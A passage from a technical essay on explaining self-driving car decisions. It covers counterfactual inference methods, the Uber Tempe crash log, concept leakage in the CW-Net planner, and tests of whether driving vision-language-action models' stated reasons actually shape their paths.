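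The objection to this model is that we cannot use data to choose it over its rivals, as Oberst and Sontag themselves say. They knew of no other model that obeyed their rule and could reproduce any set of probabilities, but *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) cites later work that found some. These models can give different counterfactuals. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) proposes choosing from a family of models by a measurable criterion, such as how much the estimated effects vary. This makes the estimates more precise, but they can still be wrong about a given crash.

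*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) instead calculates bounds over all the causal models that fit. It keeps counterfactual stability for the observed transition and adds the assumption that seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual, and that an outcome that could have happened but didn't cannot become more likely. Gumbel-max can violate this added assumption. In one of the paper's examples, it raises the probability of such an outcome from 0.60 to 0.65. For the crash, the paper's formulas give a range of 20% to 60%.

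The bounds are wider when the environment is more random. Their average width was 0.08 in a fairly predictable grid world and 0.55 in a noisier version. Lally and colleagues then looked for the actions with the best guaranteed result and compared them with those recommended under the Gumbel-max model. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the average worst-case return was 1,660 for their method and −85 for Gumbel-max. Their method should do better on this measure because it optimizes the worst case, but the size of the gap shows how much the recommended actions can depend on the assumed model.

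The problem does not show up in averages. When Lally and colleagues used counterfactuals to estimate a policy's average return in the noisier grid world, Gumbel-max came close to the true value. Similarly, braking leads to a crash in 40 of 100 scenes in all three columns of the crash table, and the columns differ only in which scenes those are.

Counterfactuals from an unproven model can still help find mistakes. Oberst and Sontag trained a treatment policy on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, and it wrongly scored higher in standard tests than the policy that had actually treated them. They then looked at the 10% of patients who had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. For one of them, the new policy would have stopped treatment while blood glucose was dangerously low. The model didn't include glucose, so it predicted a quick recovery. An engineer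 could likewise look for crashes where a car's model gives a suspiciously high probability that another action would have prevented the crash.

### The best sequence with a few changes

So far the alternative has been given in advance. Tsirtsis and colleagues search for it: of all the action sequences that differ from the real one in at most *k* places, which would have led to the best outcome? They use Gumbel-max to calculate the probability P̃ₜ of each transition, given what happened at step *t*. Then they work backwards from the end. Let *h*(*s*, *r*, *c*) be the best average reward obtainable from state *s* with *r* steps left and *c* changes still allowed. At step *t* = *T* − *r*, when the real action was *a*ₜ,

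$$h(s,r,c) = \max\begin{cases} R(s,a_t) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P_t(s' \mid s,a_t)\, h(s',r-1,c) \\[4pt] \max_{a \neq a_t}\big[R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P_t(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s',r-1,c-1)\big] \end{cases}$$

The top line keeps the real action, and the bottom line uses one change to switch to the best alternative. When *c* reaches zero, only the top line applies. This method is dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and reuses the answer. The computation grows as *n*²*mTk* for *n* states, *m* actions and *T* steps, whereas the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. The result is a policy, so the recommended changes can depend on how the counterfactual unfolds.

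Tsirtsis and colleagues applied it to the records of 73 people who had each received 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy for depression. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was one of 11 session themes. With up to three sessions changed, most patients would have done only slightly better, and the average improvement exceeded 3% for just a fifth of them. For one patient it was 9.5%. That patient's changes clustered around three sessions, the first of which came as the patient began to get worse, and they often replaced work on thought patterns with work on activities. A clinical psychologist involved in the original trial found this sensible. That opinion supports the advice in general but cannot show that this patient would have improved.

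The method does not carry over directly to driving. It needs a short list of states and actions. It also counts each changed time step, not each maneuver, as one change, so at 20 steps a second, three changes would allow only 0.15 seconds of braking.

Its answers also depend on the Gumbel-max assumption. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) look for the fewest action changes that would have reached a target under every causal model that fits the data. Assuming Gumbel-max often gave too low a number. The number also depends on the target. In one grid-world run that ended in a fire, changing one action was enough to avoid the fire on most paths, but reaching the goal on most paths required changing two.

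### Through other drivers or through the road

If braking would have changed the outcome, one can ask how. Part of the effect would come from the road itself, since the car would have been in a different place, and part from what everyone did next. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate the two with a mixed scene in which the car swerves but everyone then acts as they would have if it had braked. If *Y*(action, responses) is the outcome, then

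$$\underbrace{Y(\text{brake},\text{brake}) - Y(\text{swerve},\text{swerve})}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{Y(\text{swerve},\text{brake}) - Y(\text{swerve},\text{swerve})}_{\text{through responses}} + \underbrace{Y(\text{brake},\text{brake}) - Y(\text{swerve},\text{brake})}_{\text{through the environment}}$$

"Everyone" includes the car's own controller at later steps. Shapley values then divide the share of the effect that comes from responses among the controller and the other drivers. The environment's share is divided among later moments, according to how much of the uncertainty about the effect each one accounts for.

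Triantafyllou and colleagues' main example is a simulated sepsis patient whom a clinician and an AI system treat together. The treatment failed, but would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10 and given a different treatment. Of this effect, 54.4% came through the patient's condition and 45.6% through later decisions by the clinician and the AI. They suggest that a clinician who could not have foreseen the AI's responses should bear only 73.5% of the blame. The same reasoning could apply to a car maker whose controller could not have predicted how a human driver would respond.

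These percentages depend on another untestable assumption, that the noise affects outcomes in a consistent order. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice and suggest using bounds, which take more computation. The split can also change if we use the opposite mixed scene, in which the car brakes but everyone else acts as they really did.

### CEMA: simulating the scene again

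Writing down equations for a whole junction is hard, and they would have to change as vehicles come and go. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this with CEMA, a program that needs only a simulator able to continue a scene at random. They tested it on a planner that predicts where other vehicles are going and then searches for a good response. When someone asks why the car changed lanes, CEMA works as follows:

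1. **Roll back.** It returns the scene to a moment before the lane change. To explain the effect of other vehicles, it goes back further, to the start of the car's previous action.
2. **Simulate.** It runs the scene forward 100 times. The other vehicles' goals and paths vary between runs, and the planner decides what the car does. CEMA records whether the car changed lanes and what rewards it received, such as a shorter journey time.
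3. **Rank the goals.** For each type of reward, it subtracts the average in runs without the lane change from the average in runs with it.
4. **Rank the other vehicles' actions.** It fits a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from simple facts, such as whether vehicle 1 was slowing down. It does this separately for the time before the lane change and the time from its start onwards. The facts with the largest weights count as the main causes.

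A template turns the top-ranked causes into sentences. The researchers used four scenes for which experts had already explained the car's behavior.

| What the car does | What the experts say made it sensible |
|---|---|
| Changes lanes behind a car that has cut in | That car is slowing down to turn right |
| Turns right at a junction without stopping | A car on the left has stopped to let oncoming traffic pass |
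| Enters a roundabout without waiting | The approaching car is about to leave |
| Merges into a road with a queue | A driver has stopped to leave a gap |

The causes CEMA identified agreed with the experts' in all four scenes. In the first scene, it answered that changing lanes would shorten the trip and, when asked why, that the other vehicle was slower. It still found the main causes when the researchers increased the traffic in this scene to 20 vehicles, which gave it 180 facts to choose from. In a study, 200 participants rated its explanations at least as highly as the best ones other people had written.

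CEMA is described as counterfactual, but it leaves out the step of inferring the noise. Its simulations start from the earlier moment and ignore what happened afterwards. In the van example, they would not use the fact that the driver behind reacted in 0.7 seconds, and would include distracted drivers too. That is reasonable for explaining the swerve, since the driver's reaction time wasn't available to the controller either. But CEMA's collision rate for braking is therefore a prediction, and it cannot show whether braking would have been safe on this occasion.

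Because CEMA ranks causes by correlation, its regression could list an effect of the lane change as a cause. For example, another vehicle may slow down because the lane change has begun. CEMA also cannot find a cause that its simulator leaves out, such as rain if the simulated road is always dry.

### When nobody knows how the others would have reacted

Any simulator of traffic has to guess at other people's policies. Gyevnar and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the predictions about other vehicles vaguer. If the planner gives *d* possible goals or paths the probabilities θᵢ, the vaguer version is

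$$\phi_i = \frac{\theta_i + \alpha}{1 + d\alpha}$$

The usual setting of α = 0.1 changes probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08, while α = 10 makes all three nearly equal. The weights of the causes hardly changed as α increased.

This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on accurate predictions. The ranking mostly reflects how the planner responds to other vehicles, and the planner stayed the same. The chance of a collision is much more sensitive to the predictions. If 50% of drivers were distracted instead of 30%, the predicted risk of braking in front of one would rise from 30% to 50%, while "the driver behind reacts slowly" could remain the top-ranked reason not to brake. Vaguer predictions also only redistribute probability among behaviors already included in the planner's predictions, so if failing to brake at all is not one of them, no value of α will add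 it.

Learning other drivers' behavior from recordings helps only to a limited extent. In a 2026 paper, Lally and colleagues estimated a good policy's average return in a grid world from runs of a worse policy. The true average was 333.

| What is known about the environment | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 recorded runs | 183 | 398 |
| 1,000,000 recorded runs | 241 | 389 |
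| The exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

A hundred times more data removed most of the uncertainty that comes from limited data. The range in the last row would remain even if we knew the probabilities exactly, because many causal models fit those probabilities equally well.

For a single swerve, it may be more useful to work out when braking would have been safe. With a gap of 20 m to the car behind, braking would have been safe if that car's driver had reacted within 1 second and braked as hard as the car in front. An investigator can calculate that limit without a model of human drivers, then check the rear camera's footage or the other car's log for evidence of how the driver reacted.

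## Which part of the vehicle made the choice, and can it show its reasons?

Most self-driving cars produce an action through a chain of parts, which the methods so far treat as a single system. Any of these parts could have caused the swerve. *Perception* turns sensor data into a list of objects and predicts where they will go. The *planner* chooses a path. *Low-level control* converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. A *safety backup* watches for an imminent collision and can take over.

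| Part | How it could have produced the swerve |
|---|---|
| Perception | It reported a gap of 22 m when the true gap was 26 m |
| Planner | It gave swerving a better score than braking |
| Low-level control | It steered toward a route point in the next lane, although the planned path went straight ahead |
| Safety backup | It steered around the obstacle after the planner had failed to react |

An explanation can therefore be faithful to one part of the car but wrong about what the car as a whole did. In the last row, a saliency map of the planner might correctly show why the planner chose to carry on, even though the car didn't. The Mercedes-Benz CLA, already in production, has this kind of arrangement. According to NVIDIA, a neural network does the core driving while a separate safety system built from classical software runs in parallel. NVIDIA's collision avoidance can steer as well as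 brake.

### Reading the log of the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel was looking down until about a second before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

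| Seconds before impact | Object class | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path | Carried on |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary | Carried on |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Stationary, or along the lane to the left | Planned to slow down for a right turn |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the lane to the left | Continued that plan |
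| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around the object to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Found the steering plan no longer possible and withheld braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash, but the system predicted her path wrongly. It predicted paths by combining an object's tracking history with a typical goal for its class, and normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to continue along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so it treated them as stationary. Whenever the system reclassified her, it ignored her earlier tracking history, which showed her moving across the road.

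At 1.5 seconds, the system planned to swerve to her right. This made sense only if she stayed where she was, but she was walking from left to right. When the class changed back to "bicycle" 0.3 seconds later, the system predicted that she would be in the car's lane, and the plan failed.

The situation then became an emergency, which Uber defined as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay, called *action suppression*, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

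By coincidence, the car was then in almost the same position as the car in the running example. It was going 19.3 m/s and, based on the logged speeds, was about 22 m from the point of impact. At 7 m/s² it would have needed about 27 m to stop. But the police found that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s², which would have stopped it in about 21 m if the brakes had responded instantly. So "there was no room to brake" was true under the limits in Uber's software, but whether the car itself could have stopped in time was borderline. Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough to stop it in time, because braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

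The answer to "Why didn't it brake?" depends on when the questioner thinks it should have braked. The car didn't brake 1.2 seconds before impact because of the braking limits and the delay, and it didn't brake 4 seconds before impact because its classification of the pedestrian kept changing and it lost the tracking history. Uber later reran the scene in simulation with newer software, which recognized a pedestrian 88 m away and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Uber had changed several parts of the system by then, so the simulation doesn't show which change made the difference.

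The system slowed the car from 20.0 to 19.3 m/s between 4.2 and 1.2 seconds before impact because it was approaching the right turn. An outside observer could mistake this for a first reaction to the pedestrian.

A part that was switched off also belongs in the explanation. Uber's system disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever it was driving the car. The two systems used the same radar frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

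The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Those findings concern the whole test operation, but investigators could also explain the software's behavior because the system had recorded an object class, a predicted path and a plan at each moment. A network that turns camera images directly into a path leaves no such record unless its designers add one.

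### Steering that the planner did not choose

Even a complete account of the planner may not explain where the car went. Bench2Drive, a popular benchmark, tests driving models on 220 simulated routes that each contain a difficult situation. Most of these models output a path, and a controller supplied with the benchmark can turn that path into steering commands. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that this controller often ignores the path.

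The controller calculates one steering angle toward a point about 4 m ahead on the model's path and another toward a point on the prescribed route. It uses the route angle if that is smaller, or if the car is far off course. Suppose the model plans a swerve around an obstacle, and its path is 1 m to the side at the 4 m point. The angle toward that point is about 14°. If the route point is 60 m straight ahead, its angle is zero, so the controller uses zero and the car continues toward the obstacle. An attribution for the planned path, such as the ones Yang and colleagues computed, could correctly identify why the model planned the swerve even though the car didn't carry it out.

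In some scenarios, the controller replaced the model's steering in more than half of all frames. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues turned this off and reran two models on a ten-route subset:

| | Score with replacement | Score without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 |
| No sensors, constant speed, steers toward the route point | 48.57 | – |

Much of UniAD's performance therefore came from the controller, whereas VAD's hardly depended on it. Ten routes are a small sample, and only two of the eight models in the wider study used this controller. But logging both angles and recording which one the controller used is a simple check.

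A safety wrapper can have a similar effect for better reasons. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes one that takes a rough path from any planner, turns it into limits on where the car may be at each moment, and calculates a new path within them. In 1,602 simulated scenarios with a planner trained to imitate people, the car averaged 0.057 front collisions per scenario when it followed the planned path without regard to obstacles. With the wrapper's full set of limits, it averaged 0.008 but covered much less distance (136 m instead of 215 m).

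On a test track, the same planner twice failed to stop for a car ahead when the wrapper enforced only the map's limits, and the safety driver had to step in. Rerunning the scene in simulation confirmed that the planned path would have caused a collision and that the full wrapper would have prevented it. When the researchers repeated the track tests with the full wrapper, the car stopped safely. A passenger would have concluded that the planner could stop for other cars, although only the wrapper's settings had changed. Rerunning a scene with one part changed at a time is the most direct way to find which part was responsible.

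### CW-Net: scoring paths through named concepts

The self-driving company Motional later used the same wrapper to test a planner that shows some of its reasons. Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and Motional published the method, called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in *Nature*, in September 2026. It modifies a planner that scores candidate trajectories with a neural network:

1. The planner generates a set of candidate trajectories.
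2. Its original *encoder* summarizes the scene and each candidate as a list of numbers. The encoder is frozen, so training does not change it.
3. A new *concept layer* converts those numbers into scores for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
4. A new *reward layer* calculates a score for each candidate from its concept scores alone, and the planner picks the best candidate.

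For scene *x* and candidate τᵢ, with encoder *E*, concept layer *g* and reward layer *h*,

$$\hat{c}_i = g\big(E(x,\tau_i)\big), \qquad R_i = h(\hat{c}_i), \qquad \text{choice} = \arg\max_i R_i$$

This resembles reward decomposition, but the components are descriptions of the situation instead of parts of a reward.

CW-Net is trained to make its concept scores match labels and its final choice match the original planner's. The training data contained 130 million labeled examples, according to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), one of the researchers, puts the difference in driving performance between CW-Net and leading planners at less than 1%. A small average difference doesn't guarantee that CW-Net and the original planner make the same choice in every scene. When CW-Net drives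 the car, its concepts can explain that drive, but an engineer can't assume they also explain what the original planner would have done.

### The cone and the cyclist

The team tested CW-Net on a private track and on public roads in Las Vegas, using an early experimental planner with known weaknesses. They describe cases involving parked vehicles, a traffic cone and a cyclist. In the cone and cyclist cases, the safety driver's explanation for the car's behavior was sensible but wrong.

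The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped, which ruled out the driver's theory. This was a test with a counterfactual input, and it didn't depend on CW-Net. CW-Net's display indicated "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. The researchers could check that explanation by replaying the scene with the concept set to zero to see whether the planner drives on.

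The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, so the driver assumed the planner was accounting for the cyclist. CW-Net showed that it wasn't. The car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner chose a path that would have led to a collision, and only the emergency backup stopped the car. After seeing the display, the driver rightly became more cautious around the cyclist.

This case also shows a limit on what the concepts can explain. The car braked for the cyclist because of a backup that doesn't use the concepts, so this stop is an exception to Tomov's claim, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The useful clue for the driver was that the planner's reasons didn't include the cyclist, yet the car had stopped. A display that also showed "emergency backup active" would have made the true cause much easier to find.

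In a larger online study using real situations from Las Vegas, CW-Net's explanations made non-experts significantly better at predicting what the car would do. This is useful, but an explanation can help people predict a system without describing how it works, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights showed.

According to MIT AeroAstro, the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, but near the cone, CW-Net indicated a stopped vehicle that wasn't there.

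Like a wrong collision estimate, this kind of false alarm can still be the real reason for a stop if the planner scored the path as though a vehicle were ahead. But it could also mean that the concept has come to represent something else.

### Does a concept mean what its label says?

The claim that CW-Net is causally faithful has a solid basis. The reward layer receives only the concept scores, so those scores must determine which path the planner picks. However, each score may also contain information that its label doesn't describe.

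Suppose every training scene has an obstacle ahead, and the next lane is free in half of them. The original planner swerves when the lane is free and brakes when it is blocked. The new concept layer scores "obstacle ahead" as 0.9 when the lane is free and 0.8 when it is blocked. Both scores count as "present", so the concept is correct in every scene. But because the score depends on whether the lane is free, the reward layer can use it to choose the correct maneuver. The display would give "obstacle ahead" as the reason for both maneuvers and omit the state of the next lane, which determined the choice.

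Researchers call this *leakage*. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it with mutual information *I*, which is the amount that one variable reveals about another. A concept leaks information about the decision *Y* if its learned score ĉ reveals more than its true label *c*:

$$I(\hat{c}\,;Y) > I(c\,;Y)$$

In the example, the true label is the same in every scene, so it carries no information about the choice, while the learned score carries one bit, enough to tell a swerve from a stop. A concept can also leak information about other concepts, as when "close to cyclist" partly records whether the road ahead is clear.

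Parisini and colleagues demonstrated leakage with two yes-or-no concepts and a target that was "yes" if either concept was. When training put little weight on getting the concepts right, the scores for the first concept looked more like the target than like the concept itself. The researchers identify several causes, including concept scores that can hold too much information, too little emphasis on the concept labels, and an incomplete set of concepts. An incomplete set is a likely problem for driving, where no short list covers everything that matters, and the MIT release lists adding more concepts as future work. CW-Net's second training target also encourages leakage if it influences the concept layer, because any extra information that helps reproduce the original planner's choice improves the training score.

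*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect a model's performance. Good driving is therefore not evidence that a controller is free of leakage. Accurate concepts don't rule out leakage either, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026).

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a better test. It retrains image classifiers after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so the labels no longer describe the images. A model that relies only on what the labels mean should then do no better than chance. One model, LF-CBM, remained almost as accurate as before because its final layer predicted the answer from small differences in the concept scores. The same test would show whether CW-Net can reproduce the original planner's choices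 with meaningless concepts.

That would measure how much the design can leak, not whether leakage affected a particular stop. To check a single stop, an engineer could round every concept score to 0 or 1 and recalculate the choice. If the car would still stop, small differences in the scores were not needed to produce that choice. In the swerve example, rounding turns both 0.9 and 0.8 into 1, so the planner receives the same score for a free lane and a blocked one.

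Parisini and colleagues note that designers can also rule out leakage in advance by training the two layers separately on true labels and passing only yes-or-no concepts between them. The resulting model is usually less accurate because it can use only the information in the concepts. For a planner, that drop in accuracy would show how much of its driving the named concepts fail to explain.

### Comparing the swerve with the braking candidate

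CW-Net's display showed only the concepts for the chosen trajectory. This is a poor way to explain why the car swerved instead of braking, because the main reason may be a danger that the swerve avoided. But the network scores concepts for every candidate trajectory, so the scores for the rejected ones are also available.

Suppose the reward layer is a simple weighted sum of three concepts:

| Concept | Weight | Score on swerve path | Score on braking path | Contribution to the difference |
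|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | −6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +4.8 |
| Changing lanes | −2 | 0.9 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Close to another vehicle | −3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| **Total reward** | | **−3.6** | **−6.0** | **+2.4** |

A display limited to the swerve would highlight "changing lanes", which describes what the car is doing and counts against the swerve. The last column gives the contrastive explanation. The braking path approached a stopped vehicle, and avoiding that outweighed the drawbacks of changing lanes and passing close to another car.

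If the reward layer is not a weighted sum, an analyst can replace the swerve's concept scores with the braking path's one at a time and see how the reward changes. Computing Shapley values means doing this in every possible order and averaging the changes. Leakage affects this comparison too, because a difference in the "approaching stopped vehicle" score may partly reflect something else.

Comparing a planner's scores can explain why the vehicle swerved instead of braking only if the planner scored braking. If the planner never generated that option, or a safety check discarded it before scoring, the explanation is in the step that left it out. An engineer needs a record of the rejected candidates and the rule that rejected each one.

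### Planners that people can read throughout

Another approach is to choose the action without a neural network. A *decision tree* is a series of questions, such as whether the gap is shorter than the stopping distance, and each answer leads to another question or to an action. The questions and answers that led to "swerve" explain the choice, and the first question where a different answer would have led to "brake" shows what made the difference.

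A decision tree can be built from an existing network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) runs a trained network to collect many state-action pairs, fits a tree to them, then removes branches while measuring the effect on reward. The tree gives the real reasons for an action if it drives the car. If the network keeps driving and the tree only imitates it, the tree may give the wrong reasons for a particular swerve.

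*ADRD* (2025) has a language model write a decision tree. One component describes driving tactics in words, including when to use each one and which takes priority, and another turns them into Python code. The code then chooses the maneuvers, so an engineer can find and edit the rule behind an unwanted maneuver, which is much harder to do with the weights of a neural network.

Planners can also compare many paths and stay readable. The best-known example is PDM-Closed, which *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025) describes. It generates candidate paths with different speeds and sideways offsets, assumes that other road users keep their current velocity, simulates each candidate and adds up penalties that people have defined. These cover collisions, time to collision, progress, comfort, the speed limit and staying on the drivable road. Subtracting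 one candidate's penalties from another's explains the choice, and the meaning of each penalty is clear.

The evidence is mixed on whether such a simple planner drives worse than a neural network. *CaRL* (2025) compared planners on nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates traffic from recorded drives, and PDM-Closed outperformed every planner trained purely by imitation. The best openly available imitation planner scored 10 points lower than PDM-Closed when the other vehicles reacted to the car. CaRL's own planner, which learns from reward, was the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed both with and without reacting traffic. *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents a newer rule-based planner that also does significantly better than PDM-Closed.

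A planner's score depends partly on how the other vehicles in the test behave. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the benchmark's traffic with vehicles that react more realistically, rule-based planners scored lower and learned planners scored higher. Part of the rule-based planners' lead may therefore have come from unrealistic traffic.

Learned methods also do better in difficult scenes. *PLAN-S* (2026) compares two ways of assigning a cost to each patch of road, one using hand-written rules and the other a neural network. The rules scored 89.36 overall and the network 89.07. The network scored 17.2 points higher on hard scenes, but the rules did better on medium and easy ones. Using the network only for hard scenes would have raised the overall score to about 90.76. People could then follow how the car assigned costs for most of its driving, but not in the emergencies they most want explained.

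A rule-based planner, PDM-Lite, also had the best driving score, 96.59, in Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' comparison of eight models. However, the simulator gives PDM-Lite information that a real car would have to extract from its sensors. On the road, a planner with readable rules still depends on perception, which usually relies on neural networks. In the Tempe crash, clear cost terms would have shown that the planner predicted no collision, but to explain that prediction, investigators would still have needed to find out why the perception system kept changing the pedestrian's class.

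## Can a driving model's stated reasons be believed?

Some driving models write a reason each time they plan. A *driving VLA* (vision-language-action model) takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes text about the scene, and then outputs a path for the next few seconds. Before swerving, it might write "Nudge left because a stopped van is blocking our lane." That sentence explains the swerve only if the path depended on the sentence and the maneuver depended on the van.

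### How the text can reach the path

A driving VLA writes text *z* from its observation *o*, then produces a path *a* from both:

$$\pi(a,z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\;\pi(a \mid z, o)$$

Because *o* appears in the last term, the images can affect the path without passing through the text. CW-Net's design closes off that route, since its reward layer receives only the concept scores. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four VLAs with three kinds of link between text and path:

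| Link | Models | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Same stream of tokens | AutoVLA | The model writes words, then continues with tokens that stand for movements. Each token depends on everything before it. |
| Separate path generator | Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5 | A language model writes one sentence. A second network draws on the language model's internal record of the images and the sentence to generate a path. |
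| Planning embedding | ORION | The model answers questions about the scene, then condenses its internal state into a list of numbers. The path generator receives those numbers instead of the words. |

They left out another model, OmniDrive, because its path generator doesn't use the text. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 130 methods, that text may look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action. They also describe models that learn from written reasons but write little or nothing while driving, so there may be nothing to check.

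### Reasons written by onlookers

This worry predates VLAs. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues distinguished *rationalizations*, which justify behavior after the event, from *introspective explanations*, which draw on the system's internal state. They built a text generator for each kind of explanation, both for the same controller.

The controller gives each region *i* of the image a weight α, and regions with no weight cannot affect the controls. The text generator has weights of its own. To make its explanations introspective, Kim and colleagues added a training penalty that grows as the two sets of weights move apart:

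$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i^{\text{controller}} \log \frac{\alpha_i^{\text{controller}}}{\alpha_i^{\text{text}}}$$

The rationalizing version had no such penalty. In one scene, the controller gave weight to the car in front. The introspective version's explanation described this car as moving slowly, while the rationalizing version's explanation described it as turning right.

Human judges accepted the two kinds of explanation at nearly the same rate across 250 clips: 66.0% for the introspective explanations and 64.0% for the rationalizations. A third version, which used the controller's own weights directly, got 62.4%. The judges could see only whether an explanation suited the video, so their ratings measure plausibility. The penalty doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because two networks can use the same part of an image for different purposes. Kim and colleagues finished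 training the controller before they trained the text generator, so the text could not have influenced the driving.

The training text came from people who watched 77 hours of other people's driving and explained it as a driving instructor would. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are themselves rationalizations, since nobody can ask a controller why it acted as it did.

Newer datasets have the same origin, though their makers are more careful. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticizes earlier datasets for citing events that had not yet happened when the car acted. Its training text links each reason to a specific driving decision and includes only the factors that motivated that decision. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) extracts the maneuver from the car's motion in a recorded drive, asks several vision-language models why a driver would do that in this scene, and keeps the reason they agree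 on most. A model trained on such text learns what a sensible observer would write about a maneuver, which may not match what its own path generator responds to.

### Editing the reason

Manalu and colleagues kept the images fixed, changed the text a model had written, and generated the path again. Any change of wording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

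$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}},\, a_{\text{own}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}},\, a_{\text{own}})$$

*D* is the average distance between two paths. It is then divided by the distance the path moved when the cameras were blanked, which was 2.4 to 3.3 m depending on the model and dataset. In the table, AutoVLA and ORION drive 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset, and the Alpamayo models drive 349 scenes from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV.

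| Edit | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 19.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 16.6% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Swap in a decision from another scene | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Rewrite the decision as a mistaken one | 8.3% | −0.7% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| Negate the decision with a template | 0.7% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 18.3% |

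AutoVLA and ORION responded more to whether normal text was present than to what it meant. AutoVLA did so on the NVIDIA scenes as well. For ORION, text telling the car to do something else had no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to only one of the three changes of meaning.

Alpamayo-1.5 is the only model that responded consistently to the meaning of its sentence, but deleting the sentence changed the path no more than rewording it did. The images and the car's recent motion are apparently enough to produce the usual path, though a contradictory sentence can change it. This resembles the car whose camera and radar both detect the obstacle, where removing either one changes nothing.

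Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasons and actions is weak, but the 14% to 19% effect amounts to about 0.5 to 0.6 m on average along the path and 1.6 to 2.1 m at its end. In the running example, 2 m is the difference between hitting the van and missing it. Blanking the cameras is also a severe comparison, because a phrase like "nudge left" doesn't describe the shape of the lane, so even a model that followed its text perfectly would need the images to drive. However, *D* counts movement in any direction, so a model that slowed down when given "nudge right" would still appear to be responding to the text.

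### Does "left" mean left?

Manalu and colleagues used a simpler test that involves no editing. They took the scenes in which a model had written that it would move left or right and checked which side its path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | – |
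| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

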